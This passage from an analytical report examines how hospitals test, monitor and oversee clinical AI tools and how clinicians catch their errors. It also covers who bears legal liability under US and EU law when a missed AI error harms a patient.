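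### What US hospitals test

Local testing is becoming more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning in their patient record systems, the share that evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that evaluated bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% reported evaluating or monitoring models after launch. These are the hospitals' own reports, and a brief check on a few dozen patients could count as an evaluation.

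The figures also provide little information about language models. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports on a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals, in which 31.5% had generative AI built into their record systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* measured hospitals' experience of evaluating AI by asking about predictive models, which produce risk scores. A hospital could therefore count as an experienced evaluator without ever testing a note drafted by generative AI.

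The American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire has a separate question about evaluating generative AI. Its example of accuracy is sensitivity or specificity for predictive models, but "usefulness of generated text" for generative AI. A useful draft can still contain a dangerous mistake, like the Davis note that told a patient to start aspirin.

Hospitals also report how many of their tools they have development and testing information for, and who is accountable for evaluating the models. The questionnaire has no questions about overrides, the time clinicians have for review or the share of errors they catch. A hospital could therefore give the best possible answer to every question about evaluation without knowing that share.

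Some hospitals may lack the means to do more. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes an industry report in which 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to set risk-based standards for how vendors measure their devices after deployment and to help with hospitals' infrastructure problems.

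### Training and launch

Before launch, the hospital trains its staff and tells them to check the tool's output. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is enough. They cite research across industries suggesting that neither training nor holding people accountable is a viable remedy for automation bias. In their view, hospitals have to give clinicians the time, information and working conditions they need to check the output.

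Some tools reach patients without any of these steps because clinicians start using them on their own. Preston and colleagues cite research in which clinicians may have adopted AI scribes without oversight from their organisation. It is unclear how common this is. More than 80% of physicians who responded to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, but that figure doesn't show how many were using tools their hospital had approved.

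### Monitoring after launch

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of what can happen without good local evidence. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, developed it to warn hospitals about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Outside researchers later found that it performed substantially worse than the company had reported, and its many incorrect or irrelevant alerts wore clinicians out. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes it among the documented cases in its discussion of the "accountability vacuum", where it is unclear who is responsible for tasks such as validating, monitoring and correcting a tool, or nobody does them in practice. Clinicians could ignore the alerts, but that could not help patients whose sepsis the model had missed.

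Guidance on what to monitor is still limited. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) covers 39 sources on monitoring methods, found in a search up to November 2023. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine described methods that someone had tested or used in clinical practice. Most sources proposed standard accuracy measures such as sensitivity and specificity, but few explained why.

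Andersen and colleagues did not count a physician's decision to use or reject an individual output as monitoring. This is sensible because the hospital learns nothing about the tool from these decisions unless somebody collects them and looks for a pattern.

Monitoring is difficult partly because hospitals may learn the right answer late or never. The tool can also change the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient stays well, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Hospitals can instead watch for changes in the tool's inputs or outputs, but Andersen and colleagues point out that such changes don't reliably show whether its performance has changed.

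Even when a hospital knows the right answers, it needs time to detect a decline in a tool's accuracy. If the tool's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a standard statistical test needs about 185 checked cases for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A hospital that checks 20 cases a week would need about nine weeks.

Clinicians may stop helping to monitor an AI tool once the deployment project ends. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises an unnamed review of 12 deployment studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live is too strong, because a hospital may have a mechanism that the published study leaves out. With only 12 studies, up to about 22%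 of deployments could have such a mechanism even if the studies were a random sample and reported everything.

Hospitals can also learn from each other's incidents. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Pooled reports could reveal a fault that each hospital has seen only once. But people can report only what they notice, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that the tool was failing.

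### The signature on an AI-written note

Ambient scribes depend more than most tools on the clinician's signature. Preston and colleagues note that these scribes typically don't qualify as medical devices in the UK, and that the NHS registry of 24 suppliers is self-certified. The only independent checks may therefore be the hospital's own assessment before launch and the clinician's review afterwards.

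In the Davis pilot, physicians found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of drafts. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have to catch about one such error every day before signing. Physicians left 143 of 960 notes unedited. If those drafts were as error-prone as the rated ones, about eight of them contained a potentially serious error. The real number may well be lower, since good drafts need less editing. But the number of missed errors across all 960 notes could be higher, because a doctor can fix a typing mistake in a note and still miss a wrong drug.

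Careful review also takes some of the time the scribe is supposed to save. At two minutes per 500-word note, reading 20 notes a day takes 40 minutes, before any corrections. Preston and colleagues argue that the promise of saving time can itself pressure clinicians to check quickly. A hospital that judges its scribe by minutes saved could therefore record a success because its doctors had stopped reading the notes properly.

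Omissions and slight changes of meaning can be hard to find even with enough time to check. Preston and colleagues give the example of a scribe turning a tentative discussion into a definite action. If a doctor and patient only discuss a possible referral but the note records it as agreed, a secretary who was not in the room may have to work out what they decided. A scribe that saves time in the consultation can therefore create extra work for someone else, which a study of the doctor's time alone would miss.

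Recording can also change what patients are willing to discuss. If a patient doesn't mention drug use because the scribe is recording, even an accurate note of the conversation may lack something the doctor needed to know.

Preston and colleagues want hospitals that rely on this review to design it as a safety-critical task. Hospitals would decide when clinicians review the draft, how long they have, what they can check it against, and who resolves differences between the note and the orders in the patient's record. They also question whether the scribe should write the whole note. For example, the software could help the doctor recall what the patient said while the doctor writes the diagnosis and plan. Their paper is a viewpoint with no measurements of its own, so whether this design reduces errors still needs testing.

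### Withdrawing review in Utah

Utah's 2026 pilot of AI prescription renewals instead assumed that physician review could be temporary, and planned to withdraw it in stages. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls the starting point of such a process "human in the loop", meaning that someone reviews each output before anyone acts on it. It calls the end point "human on the loop", meaning that the tool acts first, and staff check selected actions afterwards or handle the cases it escalates.

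There is a reasonable case for trying this with renewals. A clinician has already chosen the drug, so the decision is narrower than for a first prescription, and a patient who waits too long for a renewal may miss doses. If the AI rarely makes a dangerous mistake, reviewing every renewal could resemble the review of Tool C. Planning to withdraw the safeguard also makes someone decide what evidence would justify withdrawing it.

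However, evidence from the reviewed stage depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors. If they would have caught every such error, the AI's true rate is probably no higher than about 1.2%. If they would have caught only half, the same result is compatible with a rate of 2.4%, or 240 dangerous errors in 10,000 unreviewed renewals. Hiding some simulated unsafe requests among the 250, such as one from a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail, would help show how far to trust a review that finds no errors.

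A clean record made up mostly of renewals for cholesterol tablets would be weak grounds for ending review of blood thinners. A rule that ends review after a fixed number of renewals therefore protects patients less than one that also requires a low error rate for each type of drug.

To judge such a pilot, outsiders would need separate results for each stage, including how many renewals physicians changed and why, how many errors later audits found, and whether patients missed fewer doses. They would also need follow-up long enough to reveal omissions, since a patient whose prescription was renewed without a needed blood test may feel well for months.

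### What a hospital can do now

Hospitals can gather much of the missing evidence themselves. A silent trial tests only the software, but it is a good start for a risky tool. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, an expert consensus, suggests shorter silent trials for lower-risk tools. The main drawbacks are the staff time needed to compare outputs with outcomes and the delay before patients can benefit.

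The hospital can use the same months to test its clinicians with seeded errors. If ten radiologists each read 40 archived scans, half of them with a wrong AI output, the test takes about 33 hours of their time at five minutes a scan. If they catch 80% of the errors, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points, assuming the same modest correlation among each clinician's judgements as in the earlier sample-size example. That is precise enough to distinguish strong review from review that misses half the errors. Published experiments show that such tests are feasible and can expose weak review, but not that hospitals that run them go on to harm fewer patients.

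After launch, logging overrides takes little of clinicians' time. If choosing a reason takes ten seconds, 640 overrides take less than two hours in total. The reasons matter because a doctor may reject a correct recommendation when the patient has refused the treatment, and the hospital should not count that as an AI error.

The log can't show which wrong outputs clinicians accepted, so someone also has to recheck a random sample of accepted outputs. If a specialist rechecks 300 and finds none wrong, the true share of accepted outputs that are wrong is probably below 1%. At five minutes each, the 300 rechecks take 25 hours.

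Someone then has to act on the results. In the American Hospital Association's questionnaire, a hospital can name a senior executive, two kinds of committee, department leaders and IT staff as jointly accountable for evaluating its models. A single named owner needs protected time and the authority to suspend the tool. The evidence that having such an owner improves safety is mostly indirect. For example, Gaube and colleagues identified the risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

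The owner also needs a stopping rule. The EU AI Act will require hospitals to suspend a high-risk system in some circumstances, but it sets no numerical trigger. A hospital might audit 100 outputs a month and suspend the tool if it finds 10 or more errors. If the tool is normally wrong 5% of the time, this rule has about a 3% chance of suspending it needlessly in any month, but nearly a 30% chance over a year. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the rule has a 55% chance of stopping the tool at the first audit and an 80% chance by the second. A lower trigger would catch the fault sooner but cause more needless suspensions.

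The same approach can apply to the reviewers. If the risk assessment relied on clinicians catching 90% of dangerous errors and a seeded test shows that they catch only 60%, the hospital should reopen the approval, even if the software's accuracy has not changed.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for evidence can also harm patients. In the Spanish breast-screening trial, the AI strategy found about one more cancer per 1,000 women. A programme that screens 30,000 women a year and delays a similar tool by a year would find about 30 fewer cancers, though it would also recall about 210 fewer women. The dermatology assistant CORA made physicians considerably more accurate in an experiment, even though they caught only about a third of its errors. A hospital that allowed such a tool only if physicians were good at catching its errors would miss that improvement.

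Demanding this evidence only for AI may also be inconsistent. Hospitals rely on colleagues and pharmacists to catch human mistakes, and they keep wards open even when they don't know how many mistakes those people catch.

These are good reasons not to require a large trial of oversight before every launch, but weaker reasons for skipping the smaller tests. A seeded test can run during a silent trial and the override log begins at launch, so neither delays the launch. A hospital can also introduce a tool on randomly chosen days, as in LungIMPACT, so that some patients benefit while the hospital collects evidence.

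Small hospitals would find even this hard, as an independent hospital may not have ten radiologists to test. Independent hospitals were also 26.8 percentage points less likely to adopt machine learning than those in a health system, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Several hospitals could share archived cases and split the cost of agreeing on the right answers, though each would still need to test its own staff.

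How long a hospital waits before launching a tool should depend on how much the tool's approval relies on clinicians' review. If the tool would be safe enough without any checking, or its errors are easy to reverse, the hospital can reasonably launch it and measure oversight as it goes. But Tool A was approved only on the assumption that clinicians would catch 90% of its dangerous errors. For every 10,000 outputs, 30 more of these errors reached patients than the committee expected, which a few weeks of testing could have prevented.

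## Who answers when oversight fails

When a clinician misses an AI error and the patient is harmed, the clinician is usually the first to answer for it. The hospital, the device maker and the developer of the underlying model may share the liability. Dividing it fairly is difficult if nobody has measured how often clinicians catch such errors.

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. His doctors want to give him t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a brain bleed much worse, so they order a head scan first. The hospital's software, which a device maker built on another company's imaging model, marks the scan as clear. The radiologist agrees. Both miss a small bleed, and the drug leaves the man disabled. The hospital's risk assessment listed the radiologist's review as the safeguard, but nobody had tested that safeguard.

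### One missed bleed, four possible defendants

The details vary between countries and US states, but the man's possible claims look broadly like this.

| Defendant | Duty | What the man must show |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Read the scan as a reasonably competent radiologist would | A competent radiologist would have found the bleed, and finding it would have prevented the harm |
| Hospital | Take reasonable care in choosing, introducing and monitoring tools, and answer for its employees' negligence | An employee was negligent, or the hospital's own failings led to the injury |
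| Device maker | Sell a reasonably safe product and warn of its risks | A defect or a missing warning caused the harm |
| Model developer | Supply a component that is not itself defective | The model was defective, or its developer helped to build it badly into the device |

To make a case against the radiologist, the man's lawyer will ask another radiologist whether the bleed was visible. That expert knows there was a bleed, which makes it look easier to find than it was. There is no measured detection rate, which would help correct for this hindsight.

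The lawyer could argue that the hospital relied on a safeguard it had never tested. The hospital would reply that hardly any hospital tests it, and courts judge care partly by what others in the same position do. The lawyer would also need to show that testing would have prevented the injury. If a test had shown that radiologists catch 90% of the software's misses, the hospital would probably have carried on as before and the man would still have been injured.

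The device maker would defend itself by citing its instructions to have a radiologist review every scan. That defence is weak if the company knew, or should have known, that radiologists miss many of the software's errors. Without a test of the review, the company can't show that it worked, though the lawyer would also have difficulty proving otherwise. The model's developer is even harder to hold liable, since it may have had no part in designing the finished device.

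Testing can also create evidence against whoever does it. If a hospital finds that its radiologists catch only 40% of the software's misses and changes nothing, the test results show that it knew about the problem. US law keeps out of court some of the safety information that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations, but a cautious hospital lawyer might still prefer not to have the figure.

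### Why the clinician usually answers

At an American Medical Association (AMA) panel reported by Medical Economics, one speaker told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" when they use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, has taken a similar position. Criticising the federation's principles, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that they would make the physician solely liable for harm.

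There are good reasons for this default. The clinician can examine the patient and may know something the software wasn't given, such as a recent fall or use of a blood thinner. A medical board can discipline a doctor but not a piece of software. A patient also benefits from having one identifiable professional who must explain the decision, because if four parties share responsibility, each can blame the others and delay an answer.

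Holding doctors responsible may also encourage them to check the software's results. A radiologist who isn't accountable for a missed bleed has one less reason to look closely at a scan the software has cleared.

Radiologists disagree about who should take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take it and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

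### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to the default is that it makes clinicians answer for decisions that other people's design choices have largely shaped. The radiologist didn't choose the software, set its threshold for flagging a scan or decide how many scans to read in an hour.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human can absorb the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

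Whether the radiologist is in this position depends on whether anyone could reasonably have caught the error. The hospital could investigate this even after the injury by putting the man's scan into the ordinary work of 20 other radiologists, with the same wrong result from the software and no hint of what happened. If 18 of them found the bleed, the original miss would look like poor work. If only 6 did, most radiologists would probably have missed it too (the 95% confidence interval for the share who would find it is about 15% to 52%), and it would be hard to blame this one.

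Clinicians can be to blame for missing an error even when most of their colleagues would miss it too. A radiologist who never opened the scan deserves blame, however hard the bleed was to see, and so does a doctor who signs a long AI-written note after ten seconds. If radiologists in general miss most of the software's errors because they have stopped looking, their low detection rate is a weak defence.

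Courts have always judged doctors without measured detection rates, but cases involving AI give them a reason to ask for one. An expert witness usually draws on long experience of what competent radiologists see, and a wrong AI output can change what they see. Wrong advice from the dermatology assistant CORA, for example, led some physicians to abandon correct answers. Testimony about what a radiologist would see without the software therefore doesn't establish what a competent radiologist would see after a wrong output, which is the question the case raises.

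If nobody has tested whether a radiologist could realistically have detected the error, it seems fairer to put more of the burden on the hospital and the device maker, because they, unlike a single radiologist, could have arranged a test before the man was injured. The radiologist would still be answerable for failing to look, since that can be established without a study.

### US courts and clinical software

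US courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving an algorithm-driven tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The courts did not hold the developer liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

On that reasoning, a contract clause can move legal risk to doctors whether or not they can catch the software's mistakes. Courts in other states don't have to follow Alabama's, and a developer with a different contract might have lost.

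A claim against a manufacturer might rest on a failure to warn. Under the learned-intermediary rule, companies that sell prescription drugs and devices can generally warn the doctor instead of the patient. But in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it. The same reasoning would suit diagnostic software, because the hospital decides how much time and staff to devote to checking the software's output and would need to know if the company's own tests showed that users missed many errors.

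FDA clearance doesn't usually protect a manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) process, which nearly all AI devices go through. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most such claims, but only for devices that had passed the stricter premarket approval process.

A claimant may first have to persuade the court that software is a product, because product liability law developed around physical goods. If the court disagrees, the claimant generally has to prove that the company was careless, not just that its software was defective. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly finding companies responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy. Hilbert was describing AI generally,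 so courts may treat clinical software differently.

Hospitals also have their own duties. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable for failing to supervise care properly, not just for its employees' mistakes. A claimant could extend that argument to a hospital that bought an AI tool and never checked whether its staff could oversee it, though no court appears to have settled the point.

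Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that as AI becomes more common, the standard of care by which courts judge doctors may come to include its use. Doctors could then face claims for ignoring a tool as well as for trusting it. In a policy brief, the AMA asks what liability physicians face for "the use or non-use of AI tools".

Doctors may also have duties they can't fulfil alone. According to the AMA, a federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients a week has little chance of noticing that a tool misses more bleeds in one ethnic group. The manufacturer or the hospital would have to provide evidence of such a difference.

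### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, the injured man could soon have a stronger claim against the device maker. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to an injury. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products.

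Member states have until the same date to write the new directive into national law. Patients in a country that misses the deadline could be worse off, because an EU directive doesn't by itself give a patient rights against a private company. They would have to rely on existing national law, which judges would have to interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

The man would have to prove that the software was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of its reasonably foreseeable use. A company can easily foresee that a busy radiologist may come to trust its software after hundreds of correct results. Software that is safe only if the radiologist never relaxes could therefore be defective.

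The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

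If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant may only need to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure could bring confidential usability studies into court, including any that measured how many AI errors radiologists caught. If a company never ran such a study, the directive doesn't treat its absence as proof of a defect. A breach of the AI Act's human oversight rules might support a presumption of defect, but those rules don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Before then, a claimant would have to rely on other safety rules, such as the duty under EU device law to reduce use errors.

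The company's liability to the patient is not reduced if someone else, such as the radiologist, also contributed to the harm. The company can try to recover some of the compensation from others, but it can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, so a licence like the one in Alabama would be no defence to the patient's claim. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable if the model was a defective component.

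The directive applies much less to hospitals and clinicians, whose liability usually falls under national negligence law. However, a hospital that builds its own tool may count as a manufacturer.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

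The withdrawal probably matters less for supervised clinical AI than it first appears. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which the AI only advised a person, who then assessed the advice and acted. The case of the radiologist and the missed bleed fits that description fairly well. The proposal would have helped more in cases where software acts alone.

Under the Product Liability Directive, claimants generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. But a hospital that kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted the evidence well before the man sued.

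### How mock jurors judged radiologists

US juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have tested how AI affects jurors' judgement. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 with two groups of mock jurors, of 652 and 682 people. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* explains that each participant read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether AI was involved, whether it also missed the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong.

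These results for the brain bleed come from summaries by 2 Minute Medicine (2025) and Brown University (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed without AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% |
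| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 72.9% |

People sided with the patient much more often when the radiologist missed something the AI had found than when the AI had missed it too. The difference was 23 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 11 to 34 and about 130 people in each condition. The effect was smaller in the cancer case, where 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, compared with just under two-thirds when it had not.

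The AI's agreement alone gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference between 56.3% and 50.0% could easily have been due to chance. Jurors became more lenient only when they learned that the AI's "clear" results were rarely wrong. Perhaps they reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if such accurate software missed it.

But the software's error rate doesn't show whether the radiologist could have caught its mistake. Even if only 1% of its "clear" results are wrong, some of those scans could show large, obvious bleeds. No jurors in the experiment were told how often radiologists catch the AI's misses, the figure most relevant to whether this radiologist performed badly.

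One remedy may be to change when the radiologist sees the AI result. In a follow-up study by Bernstein and colleagues (2026), 282 mock jurors considered a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke, whose doctor ordered a scan before giving t-PA (AJMC, 2026). The AI flagged a bleed, and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

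Reading the scan twice made the radiologist look more careful, but the patient's outcome was the same in both versions. It isn't clear that this workflow helps clinicians catch more errors. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by having radiologists read scans twice and still leave patients no safer. AJMC notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as it did with the injured man.

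In an earlier study of treatment advice, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. In each, an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care offered no similar protection.

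All these participants read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, see the scans and discuss the case with each other. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that court-appointed experts, rather than juries, determine liability in some countries. An expert may accept more readily than a lay juror that dismissing an AI flag was reasonable.

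### How fear of liability could distort overrides

Radiologists may accept AI flags they believe are wrong if they expect jurors to punish them for disagreeing. A researcher quoted by Penn State Health News (2026) thinks they already have an incentive to defer to the AI, "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high."

Suppose the software flags possible bleeds in 100 stroke patients and 95 flags are false. A radiologist who looks carefully and dismisses 97 of them may be right 95 times, but could be sued over the other two. Accepting all 100 flags would avoid those lawsuits, but 95 patients without a bleed might then miss t-PA or receive it too late to help. Some of them could also sue, but these experiments didn't test how jurors would respond.

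Jurors see only the overrides that went wrong, not the 95 correct ones, so they can easily mistake the radiologist's independence for recklessness. The hospital's records may reinforce this impression. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings with the images, which gives a claimant's lawyer proof that the software found what the doctor dismissed. A short note of the reason for each override would give the radiologist evidence to use in response.

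This pressure applies mainly when the AI flags something. A radiologist who reports a bleed in a scan the AI has cleared runs little risk of a claim for missing one. Fear of lawsuits could therefore encourage clinicians to look for the AI's misses but discourage them from rejecting its false alarms. Telling jurors that the AI's "clear" results are rarely wrong made them more forgiving of a radiologist who had failed to catch a miss, so it might weaken the incentive to look for misses.

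In a survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of respondents from the Society of Breast Imaging named fear of litigation as a source of stress. But the experiments measured jurors' views rather than radiologists' behavior. To show that liability changes whether radiologists override AI, researchers would have to give them the same cases under different legal rules and compare their decisions.

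### Who doctors and manufacturers want to answer

In autumn 2026 the AMA campaigned to move some of the liability away from physicians. Its framework assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's legal costs.

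Bettelheim reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors it causes.

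The AMA's strongest example is an AI recommendation that looks plausible but is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A physician may have no way to check what information the software used, and holding that physician responsible would clearly assign responsibility without control.

The proposed protection is harder to apply to an error the physician could have checked for. If the manufacturer intends a radiologist to review every scan, a radiologist who signs without looking isn't using the product as intended. Lawyers would still argue about whether the review was adequate, and without a measured detection rate, the dispute would be as hard to settle as it is now.

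The campaign is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's other policies. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight and prevent it from making decisions autonomously. Physicians who insist on making the final decision will find it difficult to disclaim all responsibility for it. The two positions are compatible if physicians answer only for what they can realistically check, but someone has to establish what they can check.

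Groups representing doctors and hospitals made a similar argument in their comments on the FDA's generative AI discussion paper. The agency can require manufacturers to test, label and monitor their devices, but courts and legislatures decide who pays for an injury. The FDA's authority also covers only software that counts as a medical device, which leaves out many ambient scribes.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because many systems are too opaque for hospitals to find the flaws themselves. That is a good reason for manufacturers to investigate the software, but a poor reason for hospitals to rely on them to monitor human oversight, since a hospital can count how many of a model's errors its staff catch without understanding how the model works.

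AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating these products and avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts that human oversight should influence how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but opposes using the FDA's risk grid to determine a device's legal class or route to market. These positions show that manufacturers want credit for human oversight in regulation, but neither directly addresses the AMA's demand that physicians be protected from liability when that oversight fails.

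### Sharing responsibility

Many scholars prefer to divide liability. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* (2026), a narrative review, finds that emerging liability models tend towards shared enterprise responsibility, in which the organisations that make and use a tool share the cost of its harms. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, told Law360 that some liability should fall on hospitals that buy and implement AI badly, and he also named developers.

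Under such a model, the injured man could receive compensation without first working out whose mistake mattered most. The hospital, device maker and model developer would settle their shares afterwards. They would also have a reason to find out how often radiologists catch the software's errors, since the rate would affect how much they paid. Compulsory insurance might have a similar effect if insurers charged less for tools with well-tested oversight.

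When organisations share responsibility for a tool, each might assume that another is monitoring it, so nobody does. A contract can reduce this risk by naming who tests oversight, who keeps the logs and who can suspend the tool.

### Which arrangements have been tried

Logging has advanced further in practice than other accountability measures. The MedLog deployments showed that hospitals can keep detailed records, but didn't test whether those records could be used to settle disputes over blame. The proposed review meetings for AI errors have been applied only to illustrative cases.

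US rules require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. These rules work poorly for AI errors that go unnoticed, because a radiologist who overlooks a bleed may never learn that the software overlooked it too, and staff may record the case as a human mistake. ECRI's reporting network for AI errors has a wider scope, but it opened only in August 2026.

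Some countries have long compensated injured patients without deciding who was negligent. New Zealand has a public no-fault scheme for treatment injuries, and Sweden compensates many avoidable injuries through patient insurance. Either approach could spare the injured man a lawsuit against four defendants. But paying him wouldn't reveal why both the software and the radiologist missed the bleed, so the hospital would still need to investigate.

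Researchers have hardly begun to compare these arrangements, which fits the general lack of accountability testing that Strong and colleagues found. The mock-juror experiments are the best available evidence on how a workflow affects blame, but they don't show which rules lead clinicians to catch more errors, or which get injured patients an explanation and compensation sooner.
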